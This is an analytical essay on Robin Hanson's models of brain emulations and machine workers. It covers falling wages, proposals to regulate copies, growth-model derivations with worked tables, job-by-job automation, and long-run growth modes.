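Hanson expected strong political opposition to "machine-people" who undercut human wages. He argued in 1994 that a ban in one country would only delay emulation until another country developed it, and that people might copy in secret even under a world government. Computers would also be cheaper after a delay, so the first few emulations could fill more of the jobs before others arrived. If politicians had to act, he preferred that they tax copies and give the proceeds to those who lose out.

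A tax or license fee of $10,000 a year on each copied lawyer would raise the wage to $20,000 and stop copying at 25,000 lawyers. Each copy would still have only $2,000 to spend after its costs, so neither measure would make the copies better off unless they received the proceeds.

The bioethicist James Hughes wanted to protect the copies themselves. After he attacked the essay in a 2004 book, he and Hanson debated it by email in 2006. Hughes proposed minimum wages, collective bargaining and a rule that emulations spend at least 30 percent of their computing time on their own interests. Hanson replied that wages could stay far above the cost of making an emulation only if most possible emulations never existed, which would require "Draconian" population control. The two largely agreed on the economics, including that such rules would mean fewer copies. Hughes did not mind this, because he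 thinks that only people who already exist have rights, whereas Hanson thinks that creating a life worth living is good.

They also disagreed about enforcement. Hanson imagined that an emulation costs $1 a year to run and the legal wage is $100. Employing 10,000 workers legally would cost a business $1 million a year, but an owner who secretly ran 10,000 copies of himself would pay $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would presumably not complain. To stop this, inspectors might have to check every computer in every country that could run an emulation efficiently. Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation keeping wages at more than ten times their unregulated level.

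That is a guess, but even if it is right, regulation could matter a great deal to the copies, because a tenfold increase on Beth's $10,000 would restore the original $100,000. Hughes replied that better technology would make surveillance cheaper, and he accepted that enforcement would have to be global. In the chapter summaries of *The Age of Em*, Hanson also accepts that strong global coordination could prevent low wages, but he thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage.

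High legal wages could also harm the people they are meant to protect. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson cites Paul Krugman's account of how serfdom had withered in crowded Europe by 1300 because hiring a free worker cost little more than keeping a serf. Russian landowners bound their peasants to the land in the sixteenth century, when new territory made labor scarce and would otherwise have raised wages. If emulations cost $10 a year to run and earn $100, criminals have a similar reason to steal copies and force them to work. Letting wages fall removes most of this profit, but only because free copies then earn little more than it costs to run them.

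### Slow hiring, similar minds and refusal

Hanson accepted that employers could not take on new workers as fast as factories could make them. People learn most jobs by watching colleagues, and at first those colleagues would be human. Factories and offices would run at human speed, so a faster emulation might not be worth the extra hardware. Emulations without good bodies would also threaten programmers' jobs sooner than janitors'. These limits would delay the fall in wages without changing the level wages finally reach. The essay does not estimate how long the delay would be.

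The similarity of copies might matter for longer. A hundred thousand Beths would tend to have the same ideas and miss the same mistakes. Hanson conceded that this is a disadvantage in creative work, but thought it could help in a trade like contract law, where clients value a standard service with a known reputation. In a trade that pays for originality, the thousandth copy of one mind may add almost nothing, so pay could stay higher for anyone with an unusual outlook.

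Hanson assumes that perhaps most emulations would reject the lawyer's reasoning, but the process would continue as long as a few in each trade were both willing and good at the work. He does not say in the essay how many people someone would have to scan to find them, though he later suggested that about a thousand would be enough to bring almost all wages to within roughly four times the cost of hardware.

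The argument is weaker if the most capable people also demand the most pay. Suppose Ann can do five times as much work as Beth. Ann's minimum of $38,000 then comes to $7,600 for the amount of work Beth does in a year, so clients hire Ann despite her higher minimum. Pay would fall further only if someone had both Ann's ability and Beth's modest demands. With billions of people to choose from, lenders would probably find such a person for a common trade like contract law, but they might not for work that only a handful of people can do.

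## A growth model with machine workers

Hanson built a model of this kind in 1998 and announced the first version on 30 September on the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed future technologies. He started from the Solow-Swan model, the standard textbook account of growth, in which people save part of what they produce and turn it into tools, while technology improves at a rate that nothing in the economy affects. He changed it as little as possible, making computers a separate kind of tool and allowing some of them to do people's jobs.

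### The ingredients

Output depends on technology and three inputs:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is yearly output and A the general level of technology. L is labor, M is ordinary computers, and K is every other form of capital, from factories and roads to education. Ordinary computers complement labor. Machine workers enter through labor itself:

L = H + U

Here H is the number of human workers and U is the number of machine workers, counted so that one machine does the work of one person. Adding H and U assumes that machines are perfect substitutes for people.

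Hanson chose α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02 as conservative values for the powers. Labor's power of 0.25 is well below the share of income paid as wages in rich countries, about two-thirds, because K includes education. Much of a surgeon's earnings, for example, counts as a return on education.

The three powers add up to 0.77, so doubling all three inputs raises output by only 71 percent. The missing 0.23 represents inputs that nobody can double, such as land. If each input earns its marginal product, 23 percent of income goes to the owners of these fixed factors.

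People can consume output, turn it into more K, or turn it into computers at a cost of P each. A computer costs P whether it does ordinary computing or a person's job. Hanson separated computers from other capital because their price had long been falling much faster than other prices.

### What a computer has to earn

Investors compare a computer with other things they could buy. Suppose they demand interest of 6 percent a year. A $1,000 stake in a factory that keeps its value must earn $60 a year. A $1,000 computer must earn far more, because it loses value while the investor owns it. If prices halve every two years, they fall at a continuous rate of 34.7 percent a year, so a new computer has to earn another $347 a year to cover the loss, or $407 in total. In symbols:

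Y_M = (I − growth rate of P) × P

Y_M is the marginal product of a computer and I is the interest rate. Since the growth rate of P is negative, subtracting it raises the amount that the computer must earn. A falling price therefore makes computers cheaper but also gives investors a reason to wait for next year's model.

### Why nobody builds machine workers at first

People buy ordinary computers even when they are very expensive, because under this formula the first few are extremely productive. But the first machine worker joins a labor force of billions of people, so it earns only the same wage as they do, αY/H. As long as this wage is less than a computer must earn, U stays at zero.

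The numbers below are invented, except for the rates of change. A machine worker initially costs $1 million, and its price halves every two years. Interest is 6 percent. Human wages start at $40,000 and rise by 2.8 percent a year, the rate that Hanson's values imply.

| Year | Price of a machine worker | What it must earn in a year | Yearly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $407,000 | $40,000 |
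| 2 | $500,000 | $203,000 | $42,300 |
| 4 | $250,000 | $102,000 | $44,800 |
| 6 | $125,000 | $50,800 | $47,300 |
| 8 | $62,500 | $25,400 | $25,400 |
| 10 | $31,250 | $12,700 | $12,700 |
| 12 | $15,625 | $6,350 | $6,350 |

Machine workers become worth building shortly after year six. This requires no new invention, because the machines could have done the work in year zero, but at a price no employer would pay.

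Trammell and Korinek also credit Hanson with the point that rising wages would eventually make such machines profitable even if the machines never became cheaper. If a machine worker initially has to earn 1,000 times the human wage to be profitable, the gap closes in about 18 years with Hanson's values. If computer prices never fell, however, wages would rise by only 1.4 percent a year, and the gap would take about 500 years to close.

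### Why wages then follow the price of computers

Once some investors are building machine workers, the wage has to equal what a computer must earn. If it were higher, investors would make more machine workers until the extra labor brought it down. If it were lower, they would put their computers to ordinary uses instead. So Y_L, the marginal product of labor, equals Y_M:

wage = (I − growth rate of P) × P

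With a constant interest rate, everything on the right is fixed except P, so the wage falls at the same rate as the price of computers. If that price halves every two years, the wage does too. Hanson notes that wages could fall below what a human needs to live on.

The wage formula no longer includes the size of the human workforce or the general level of technology. If a million people retired, investors would build a million more machines and pay would stay the same. Better technology still raises output, but investors respond by adding machine workers rather than bidding up wages.

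Joe Jenkins, a reader on the mailing list, objected that Hanson had assumed the machines would be slaves. Hanson replied that the results were the same either way, because an investor needs the same return whether they own the machine or lend it the money to buy its hardware.

### Growth before and after the switch

When inputs multiply together, their growth rates add up, each weighted by its exponent. Output's growth rate is therefore the growth rate of A plus α times that of L, β times that of K and γ times that of M.

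Investors determine how fast K and M grow. The return on ordinary capital, βY/K, can stay equal to a constant interest rate only if K grows as fast as Y. The return on computers, γY/M, has to fall as fast as their price, so M must grow faster than Y by the rate at which P falls.

Let g be the growth rate of output, a that of technology and h that of the human population, and let p be the rate at which computer prices fall. Before the switch, labor grows at the rate h, which gives:

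g = (a + αh + γp) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

After the switch, investors treat machine workers as they treat any other computer, so labor also grows at the rate g + p. Humans soon make up a negligible part of it, and the formula becomes:

g = (a + (α + γ)p) ÷ (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson sets technology growth at 1 percent a year and population growth at 1.5 percent, and p is 34.7 percent. Before the switch, the numerator is 1 + 0.375 + 0.69, or about 2.07 percent, and dividing by 0.48 gives growth of 4.3 percent a year. After the switch, the numerator is 1 + 9.36, or 10.36 percent, and dividing by 0.23 gives growth of 45 percent a year.

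| Continuous rates per year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +4.3% | +45% |
| Workers of both kinds | +1.5% | +80% |
| Output per worker, and pay | +2.8% | −35% |
| Doubling time of output | 16 years | 18 months |

The top line grows fivefold because the price of computers now affects all of labor's share of output as well as the computers' own 2 percent. Before the switch, falling computer prices already supplied about 40 percent of technological progress in Hanson's example.

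The bottom line falls by half because extra output pays for more capital, which produces more output. Before the switch, this feedback is weaker because people are the one major input that extra output cannot buy. After the switch, only the fixed factors limit it.

Over ten years at the new rates, output grows 90-fold and the number of workers about 2,900-fold, while pay falls to one thirty-second of its starting level. The model thus adds a rate to the Malthusian outcome described in the 1994 essay. But output per human rises nearly 80-fold. When a reader interpreted the paper as predicting general poverty, Hanson answered that humans might do all the consuming or might consume no more per head than the machines.

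Nearly all of the acceleration comes from the falling price of computers. If that price were constant, Hanson's values would give growth of 2.9 percent before the switch and 4.3 percent after it. Being able to manufacture workers would then raise the growth rate by about half, which is a large gain but far less than a tenfold increase.

### How much the numbers move

Because the formula's denominator is small, modest changes in the powers have large effects. Hanson tried raising all three powers by 20 percent, to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.024, while lowering technology growth to keep growth before the switch unchanged. The powers then add up to 0.924, so the denominator shrinks from 0.23 to 0.076, and the new doubling time is under six months.

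If computer prices halved every four years rather than every two, growth after the switch would be about 25 percent a year, and output would double in a little under three years. Hanson finds that keeping a fifth of labor's share for jobs that only humans can do has a milder effect, lengthening the doubling time from 18 months to 27.

Growth is several times faster than before in all these variations, but 45 percent is hard to take as a forecast because the same model can give 25 percent or 150 percent with inputs that few economists could rule out.

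### When technology improves with practice

In the basic model, computers get cheaper at the same pace however many are made. Hanson also tried a version with endogenous technology, based on *learning by doing*, in which producers improve as they gain experience. The general level of technology rises with all the output the economy has ever produced, raised to a power φ. The price of computers falls as experience with computers accumulates, with an exponent ψ.

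In steady growth, technology then improves at φ times the growth rate of output, and computer prices fall at ψ times the growth rate of the number of computers. Putting these rates into the earlier equations gives:

g = α̃h ÷ (1 − β − φ − γ̃ ÷ (1 − ψ))

α̃ measures how much output depends on labor that only humans supply, and γ̃ measures how much it depends on labor that computers supply, including machine workers. They start at 0.25 and 0.02. Hanson picks φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89 to reproduce the familiar economy, in which technology improves by 1 percent a year and computer prices halve every two years. In that economy, each doubling of accumulated experience with computers cuts their price by 46 percent.

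The table shows what happens when machines take over a small part of human labor.

| Human part (α̃) | Computer part (γ̃) | Bottom line of the formula | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.088 | 16 years |
| 0.241 | 0.029 | 0.006 | 15 months |
| 0.24 | 0.03 | below zero | no steady growth |

In the second row, machines have taken over less than 4 percent of what humans did. Hanson gives a doubling time of 13 months for this case, but the rounded values of φ and ψ that he published give nearly 15 months. With technology from outside, the same change would shorten the doubling time only from 16 years to 14.

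In the last row, the feedback is too strong for the growth rate to stay constant. More machine workers produce more output and more experience. That experience lowers the cost of new machines enough that the number of machine workers then grows by an even larger percentage, so the growth rate keeps rising.

Lowering ψ from 0.89 to 0.88 lengthens the doubling time in the second row from 15 months to more than five years. Nobody can measure ψ that precisely, let alone guarantee that it will hold while the stock of computers grows a thousandfold. The more robust finding is that learning by doing can turn a small amount of automation into a large acceleration, provided that experience lowers the price of computers as strongly as Hanson assumes.

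### Was the estimate conservative?

Doug Bailey, another reader on the list, asked in October 1998 why Hanson had not used endogenous technology throughout. Hanson answered that economists agreed less about how to model it, and that such models can produce a much wider range of growth rates. He wanted to avoid "the accusation that I cooked" the result. Two days later, he wrote that his choice gave "more of a lower bound on growth rates" than a realistic model.

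Leaving out this feedback makes the estimate conservative. In the basic model, an economy that doubles every 18 months improves its computers no faster than one that doubles every 16 years, even though it would have far more engineers. Sandberg (2009) makes the same point in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and adds that including the feedback would also speed up the transition from human to machine labor.

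Strong diminishing returns hold growth down too. Hanson's 23 percent share for fixed factors is several times the share of natural resources in real economies, which Trammell and Korinek put below 5 percent. With a share of 5 percent, the formula would give growth of 20 percent a year even if computers never became cheaper. Growth theorists often assume no diminishing returns when all inputs increase together.

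A lower bound also requires that none of the other simplifications make growth too fast, but several of them tend to do so.

#### A constant interest rate

Interest rates generally rise when people expect to be much richer later, because fewer of them want to save. Three months earlier, Hanson (1998) had given the usual relation in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, setting the interest rate at about 3 percent plus the growth rate of consumption per person. This gives a rate of about 6 percent before the switch and, if consumption per human grows as fast as output per human, about 46 percent afterwards.

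So the interest rate can be constant before the switch and after it, but it cannot be the same in both periods. At 6 percent, investors would want so much ordinary capital that keeping it growing by 45 percent a year would require investing nearly four times the economy's output. At 46 percent, the required investment in capital and computers together is about three-quarters of output, which is possible but roughly double the share that the same formulas imply for the economy before the switch.

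This hardly changes the fall in wages. At the higher interest rate, a machine worker of a given price has to earn twice as much, so wages would reach the levels in the lower half of the earlier table about two years later. They would still halve every two years after that.

A bigger gap in the analysis is that Hanson compares the steady paths at the two interest rates but does not calculate how an economy would get from one to the other, or how long it would take. The economy holds ordinary capital worth more than eight years of output at 6 percent, but only about one year's worth at 46 percent.

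#### Instant production and no wear

Hanson assumes that capital is ready to use as soon as someone pays for it and never wears out. These assumptions affect the timing but not the growth rates on the steady paths, which depend only on the exponents and on how fast technology, population and computer prices change.

In the June 1998 paper, Hanson put wear on capital other than human skills at about 5 percent a year. Requiring machine workers to earn enough to cover this wear as well delays the fall in wages by around four months. If machines lost 20 percent of their value to wear each year, the delay would be about a year.

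Waiting for delivery is more costly when interest is 46 percent and machine prices are falling by 35 percent. An investor who has to pay a year in advance ties up money at a high rate and then receives a machine that newer ones already undercut. To justify the order, the machine has to earn more than twice as much as it would with immediate delivery, so wages reach each level a little over two years later.

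These delays are short compared with the 16-year doubling time before the switch but long compared with the 18-month doubling time after it. An economy whose factories, mines and power stations take five years to build might spend most of a decade getting near the new growth rate. Hanson had argued in June that the world economy needs a long time to absorb even very widely useful technologies. He found it hard then to see how any single new technology could make the economy grow very fast, because it would have to improve nearly every form of capital. Machine workers come closer to meeting this requirement than most inventions, since nearly every form of production uses labor.

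#### No running costs

In the model, people can consume output or invest it, but no output goes to powering, cooling or housing the machines. Owning a machine worker therefore costs only interest and the loss in its value, so the whole cost falls as fast as the price of hardware. Leaving out these running costs matters more for growth than any other simplification in the model, but the paper does not discuss it.

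Suppose a machine worker also has the copied lawyer's running costs of $3,000 a year, and these stay constant. The wage then falls toward $3,000 but not below it. Once hardware costs much less than that, further cuts in its price barely lower the cost of labor. With Hanson's other values, output growth drops from 45 percent a year to about 7 percent, and the economy takes more than nine years to double.

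Whether this happens depends on how running costs change. If every new generation of computers needed half the electricity and space to do the same work, the total cost would keep falling as before. If efficiency improved more slowly, running costs would become the kind of bottleneck Hanson had described in June, where one lagging input limits the growth of the whole process.

Energy might even become more expensive. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, argues that if a robot could do a person's work with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, the owners of power plants could charge a great deal for that kilowatt-hour. He is responding to the worry that nobody would hire a person once such robots existed.

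The 45 percent figure rests on a conservative assumption about how technology responds to growth and a quite generous one about what machines need to keep working. It is a lower bound only if the full cost of a machine worker keeps halving every two years.

### What the fall in wages depends on

Diminishing returns affect wages less than they first appear to. If Hanson's three powers are scaled up until they add to one, there are no fixed factors, and the interest rate and the growth rate both keep rising. The rising interest rate increases what each machine must earn, but with computer prices halving every two years, wages still eventually fall by more than 20 percent a year.

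The steep fall depends instead on machine workers getting cheaper compared with everything else. If their price stayed constant in Hanson's model, wages would stop changing after the switch, or rise along with general technology if there were no fixed factors. Trammell similarly finds that if technology makes all inputs more productive in the same proportion, replacing workers with machines reliably lowers wages only when there are also diminishing returns.

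This seems to conflict with a result that Digitopoly quotes from Caselli and Manning, that average wages rise when investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Computers are investment goods, and in Hanson's model their falling price lowers wages. The results differ because Caselli and Manning's, like Simon's, depends on labor being scarce, while in Hanson's model the scarce inputs are the fixed factors. Their owners' income grows by 45 percent a year while wages fall.

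The result also depends on the assumption, expressed by the plus sign in L = H + U, that people and machines are perfect substitutes. If they are only close substitutes, a team with some of each does slightly better than machines alone. As the number of machine workers grows by 80 percent a year, people become relatively scarce, and whatever they do differently becomes more valuable. With Hanson's other values and an elasticity of substitution of 5, human pay falls by about 19 percent a year, instead of 35 percent under perfect substitution. With an elasticity of 2, it rises by about 4 percent a year. Human pay rises only when the elasticity is below roughly 2.3. Output eventually grows by about 45 percent a year in every case.

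At an elasticity of 2, workers are still easy to replace. If the price of machine labor fell by 1 percent, employers would raise the ratio of machines to people by 2 percent. The prediction of falling wages therefore holds only if machines can do most human work so well that employers hardly care which kind of worker they hire.

Hanson acknowledges that the model leaves out new kinds of jobs, which might give people work where they still differ from machines. When he lets people choose shorter hours as their wages fall, the model's growth rates don't change, because the share of time people work eventually becomes constant.

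The simplest model also makes the change unrealistically sudden. The cost of a machine worker relative to a human is the same in every job, so in the earlier table employers would not use machine workers in year six but would use them for any job in year seven.

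## When machines take over jobs one at a time

Automation has spread from one trade to the next, and wages have mostly risen along the way. In Hanson's simplest model, automation instead reaches every job at once. The second model in his 2001 paper allows for the historical pattern by letting the *human advantage*, how much more productive a person is than a machine, vary by job.

### The border job

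Hanson places every job on a line from 0 to 1, in order of rising human advantage. A job's position on the line is θ (theta), and a(θ) is the number of computers that would get as much of that job done as one person. Within a job, people and computers simply add up:

work done in job θ = a(θ) × people + computers

The jobs then combine with technology and other capital to produce output:

ln Y = ln A + β ln K + ρ × (average of ln(work done) over all jobs)

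Here ln is the natural logarithm and ρ (rho) is the power of all labor, human and machine. Averaging logarithms amounts to multiplying together the work done in each job, so more work in one job raises the value of work in every other, and leaving any job undone would reduce output to zero. A computer therefore competes with the people in its own job and complements those in all the others.

Suppose a person earns $40,000 a year and a computer costs $40 a year. An employer will hire people for jobs where the human advantage is above 1,000 and use computers where it is below. Because the advantage rises along the line, only one job, the *border job* b, can have an advantage of exactly 1,000. Machines do all the jobs below b, and people do all those above it. As computers get cheaper, b moves up the line.

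In the model, a computer that does payroll differs from one that runs a law firm only in where its job lies on the line. The model has no separate category for machine workers and no date on which anyone invents machine intelligence.

### Two equations for one wage

People hold a fraction 1 − b of the jobs, and they share what those jobs earn:

wage = ρ × (1 − b) × output per person

At the border, a person must also cost the same as the computers that could replace them:

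wage = a(b) × yearly cost of a computer

The first equation shows why wages can rise while machines spread. If output per person grows by 3 percent in a year and machines go from 50 to 51 percent of jobs, people lose 2 percent of their jobs, but the wage still rises by about 1 percent. If machines go from 50 to 55 percent instead, the wage falls by 7 percent. It falls by the same amount if machines go from 90 to 91 percent, because people then lose 10 percent of the jobs they have left.

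The second equation explains what happens later. The table shows a hypothetical economy in which a computer initially costs $40,000 a year, and that cost halves every two years. Output per person grows by 2.8 percent a year until year 40 and by 22 percent a year after that.

| Year | Jobs done by machines | Output per person | Computers that match one person in the border job | Yearly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
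| 0 | 10% | 100 | 1 | $40,000 |
| 20 | 20% | 175 | 1,600 | $62,000 |
| 40 | 30% | 306 | 2.5 million | $95,000 |
| 45 | 90% | 1,000 | 7.5 million | $44,000 |
| 49 | 99% | 2,440 | 7.5 million | $11,000 |

In the first forty years, computers become a million times cheaper, yet machines take only a fifth of all jobs, because each further job requires vastly more computing than the last. The next three-fifths of jobs require nearly the same amount of computing as one another, so machines take them in about five years. By year 45 the human advantage has reached its maximum, and after that the wage halves whenever the cost of a computer does. Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result in a later model, where wages converge to the cost of the computing that could reproduce human work.

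Hanson points out that the fall in wages depends on this ceiling. If the human advantage grows without limit toward the end of the line, wages can keep rising even as people have fewer and fewer kinds of jobs left. According to the two equations, once output is growing by 45 percent a year, as in the simplest model, wages rise if the advantage at the border goes up by at least three-quarters each time the number of human jobs halves. They rise by about 4 percent a year if the advantage doubles each time, and fall by about 6 percent a year if it goes up by only half.

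A brain emulation could do any job that the person it was copied from could do, so no person's work could be worth more than the computers needed to run one emulation, except in jobs where customers insist on a human.

### How fast the border moves

Setting the two expressions for the wage equal to each other gives the speed of the change:

a(b) ÷ (1 − b) = ρ × output per person ÷ yearly cost of a computer

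In Hanson's example, the human advantage is three times as large in the job at 0.75 on the line as in the job at 0.25. As machines' share of jobs rises from a quarter to three-quarters, a(b) triples and 1 − b falls to a third, so the left side of the equation rises ninefold. If output per person grows by 22 percent a year and computer prices fall by 35 percent a year, halving every two years, the right side grows by 57 percent a year. At that rate, a ninefold rise takes just under four years (the natural logarithm of nine, 2.2, divided by 0.57). Wages fall by 22 percent over that time, and most of the collapse comes afterwards.

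Hanson does not say why he chose 22 percent, but the figure is reasonable because it falls between the growth rates for low and high levels of automation. With the powers used for the simplest model and a human advantage that rises by the same percentage at every step along the line, output per person grows by about 16 percent a year when machines do a quarter of the jobs and by about 36 percent when they do three-quarters. Hanson's published growth formula gives lower numbers because it subtracts a term for the rising human advantage. That term does not follow from the production formula. People and machines cost the same at the border, so shifting it slightly leaves output unchanged.

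The result depends much more on the threefold difference in human advantage between the two jobs. Even if output per person kept growing at 2.8 percent a year, the change would take less than six years. But if the advantage differed a millionfold, it would take about forty years.

In *This Time Isn't Different*, Hanson uses the second possibility to explain why past predictions of mass unemployment failed. He writes that waves of excitement and worry about automation have come every few decades for centuries. If the quality a machine needs to displace people is spread fairly evenly over many orders of magnitude, steady exponential progress in machines will displace workers only slowly.

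There is some evidence for slow displacement up to 2019. Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. Hanson wrote in *No Recent Automation Revolution* that they found no change in which kinds of jobs were more likely to be automated, and no net change in the overall level of automation, though he allowed that shifts in how people use words might hide a change in the level. The data end before language models came into wide use, and slow displacement in one period does not show how long it will stay slow.

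### Rising water

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson pictured the line of jobs as a landscape in which higher ground means a larger human advantage. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are on the higher ground. Machines do the tasks under water, and the border job is at the shore. The water rises when machines get cheaper or smarter. In the 2001 model, the water level corresponds to the number of computers that one person's wage would pay for, so higher wages also raise it.

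Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), which Hanson's paper cites, had already described a "landscape of human competence" that computers were gradually flooding. Arithmetic and rote memorization were lowlands that had begun to flood half a century earlier. Chess and theorem proving were foothills that the water had just reached, and he expected the peaks, which included hand-eye coordination and social interaction, to be submerged within another half century. Moravec's water level represented computing performance. Hanson's also depends on wages and prices, so people may keep a job that a machine can do if they do it more cheaply.

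When machines' abilities relative to people vary widely between tasks, a small improvement in machines lets them take over only a few tasks and makes all the tasks people still do more valuable. The blog post *Are Machines Replacing Humans?* quotes a 2010 talk in which Hanson said that in this case "the machines getting better basically means people get richer". When machines' relative abilities are similar across many tasks, the same small improvement can let them take over a huge number at once. Hanson expected this if the cheapest smart machines were brain emulations, because their abilities relative to people would be about the same in most tasks. A machine designed from scratch might be superb at some jobs and hopeless at others, as today's AI often is, so its relative abilities would vary more.

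The blogger asked whether the United States had reached the plateau in the 1970s, when inequality began to widen. Hanson replied in the comments that it had not, because the owners of machines received less than 10 percent of world income. He added that the transition would take less than ten years once it began. Another reader thought this too fast because firms would have to install the machines and displaced workers would resist, delays that the 2001 model leaves out.

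Machines could also take over jobs quickly without doing so abruptly. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers grade language models on thousands of text-based tasks, and found that success rates were improving across short and long tasks together. Workers would see such progress coming, but might have little time to act on it.

Machines might never take over some jobs. Hanson's example is serving and entertaining rich people who want real human beings to do it. If such jobs make up a fifth of what people used to do, and buyers keep spending a constant share of their income on them, wages would first fall by up to four-fifths relative to output per person. Wages would then rise at the same rate as output per person, about 30 percent a year with Hanson's parameter values, and would recover from even a sudden drop of that size in less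 than six years.

### Adding software and training

Cheap hardware is of little use without software, which has not become cheaper nearly as fast. In a third model, Hanson therefore assumes that either a person with some training or hardware with some software can do each job. Training and software cost as much to produce as any other capital, and only hardware gets rapidly cheaper. He also assumes that people get more out of training than machines get out of software, because people start with more general knowledge.

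The main results carry over, and Hanson concludes that they are robust. There is still a single border job, growth still speeds up as machines take over, and the same equations give wages if b is the hardware's share of the work that hardware and untrained labor do together.

This is too strong for jobs that consist almost entirely of skill. Let σ (sigma) be the weight of training or software in a job, and let ν (nu) be how many times more effective a unit of training is than a unit of software. Hanson's text and his production formula disagree about which input σ belongs to. If it belongs to training and software, as the text has it, people and machines cost the same when:

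wage = yearly cost of hardware × ν^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

If training is twice as effective as software and counts for half of the job, the machine becomes competitive when its hardware costs half of a person's wage. If training counts for nine-tenths, the hardware must cost less than a five-hundredth of the wage. At constant wages, machines would take over the second job sixteen years after the first. As σ approaches one, the human advantage grows without limit, and cheaper hardware alone will never make the machine competitive. Software must also improve, which Hanson represents as a human advantage that shrinks over time.

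Emulation would avoid much of this problem, since each copy would already be trained. Hanson guesses in IEEE Spectrum that the first such machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

### Jobs that do not exist yet

Hanson acknowledges that his models leave out new kinds of jobs, so the line of jobs in them never gets longer. The models could therefore overstate the fall in wages.

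Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, object that most research on automation treats the set of human tasks as fixed, which implies that people must crowd into an ever narrower range of work. Using eight decades of American job titles, they found that most current employment is in specialties introduced since 1940. A reader of the 2010 blog post similarly argued that human decisions shape the landscape and that machines change what work consists of.

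The four-year example can be extended to include new jobs that people do far better than machines. If the human advantage again rises by the same percentage at every step along the line and growth stays at 22 percent, the economy would have to create about 27 new kinds of jobs for every 100 old ones to keep wages from falling. Two-thirds of all workers would end up in jobs that had not existed four years earlier. The historical pace is far slower. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18 percent of American workers between 2011 and 2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970.

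Faster growth might create new kinds of work sooner, but the new jobs would help people only if machines could not quickly learn to do them. The MIT researchers argue that new work pays more because it requires novel and scarce expertise. If workers could be copied, that expertise would soon be as common as any other skill.

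## Growth modes: the historical case for a sudden acceleration

In Hanson's formal model, an economy with machine workers doubles about every 18 months. His forecasts of an economy that doubles every month or every week come from a separate argument that doesn't depend on a theory about machines. World economic growth sped up enormously when people took up farming and again when they took up industry, and Hanson asks what would happen if it sped up that much again.

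He announced the idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list post of 5 June 1998, and kept revising the resulting paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, until late 2000. Most of the figures below come from the May 2000 version.

### Estimating two million years of output

Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so the economic historian Brad DeLong (1998) estimated it by multiplying population by income per head. He used population figures of about 4 million for 10,000 BC, 170 million for the year 1 and 720 million for 1750. Income statistics for the whole world began only in 1820, so he inferred earlier incomes from population growth, reasoning that people near subsistence raise more children when they are better off.

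Hanson replaced the oldest population figures, which he called "forty year old speculations", with newer estimates reaching back to two million BC. This gave him 54 data points. He measured output by the number of people it could support at subsistence income.

### Adding exponentials together

A *growth mode* is a long period in which the world economy grows at a roughly constant exponential rate. The simplest model of a sequence of modes treats output as a sum of parts that each grow at their own rate. In an invented example, an old economy doubles every 900 years and a tiny new one doubles every 15 years.

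| Year | Old economy | New economy | Growth of the total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.08% |
| 75 | 1,059 | 32 | 0.2% |
| 150 | 1,122 | 1,024 | 2.2% |
| 225 | 1,189 | 32,768 | 4.5% |

Neither part ever changes its pace, but the total grows more than fifty times faster at the end than at the start.

Hanson found that a sum of four such terms matched the data with an average error of 1.8 percent. One of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, corresponded to no obvious historical era and seemed to be there only to smooth the way into industry. He therefore tried a more flexible formula:

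output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the formula is the plain sum. A larger a makes the switch between modes more abrupt. Hanson needed only three terms with it.

| | Plain sum | Flexible formula |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting doubles every | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming doubles every | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed mode doubles every | 58 years | (not needed) |
| Industry doubles every | 15 years | 6.3 years |
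| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |

The best value of a was 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson interprets this to mean that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labor, whereas better farming released workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better technology.

Hanson preferred the flexible formula, but nobody has observed the 6.3-year doubling time it gives for industry. In that fit, the world is only halfway through the switch to industry in 2020, and growth is still picking up. The fitted values imply that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that it doubled. DeLong's series also includes a rough allowance for better goods, but extending that allowance would raise the actual growth only to about 2.3-fold.

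### From past jumps to the next one

To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson uses the past jumps between modes as a sample of possible jumps. For comparison, he adds an earlier mode in which the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. In the preferred fit, the three jumps shortened the doubling time by factors of about 150, 250 and 140. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives possible doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

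Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the precision depends on which fit he uses. The plain sum matches the data almost as well, and its jumps give new doubling times of about three weeks to four years. In June 1998, he had put the range at one month to four years. By March 2000, he was writing in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* that he basically predicted a "singularity" within a century, with a doubling time of weeks. In the abstract of the final version, he writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

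The method would have worked fairly well once before. In 1700, someone who knew that farming economies doubled output every 909 years could have divided that figure by each of the two earlier factors and predicted a new doubling time of four to six years. The actual doubling time settled near fifteen years, so the forecast would have been too fast by a factor of about three, but much closer than a forecast of no change.

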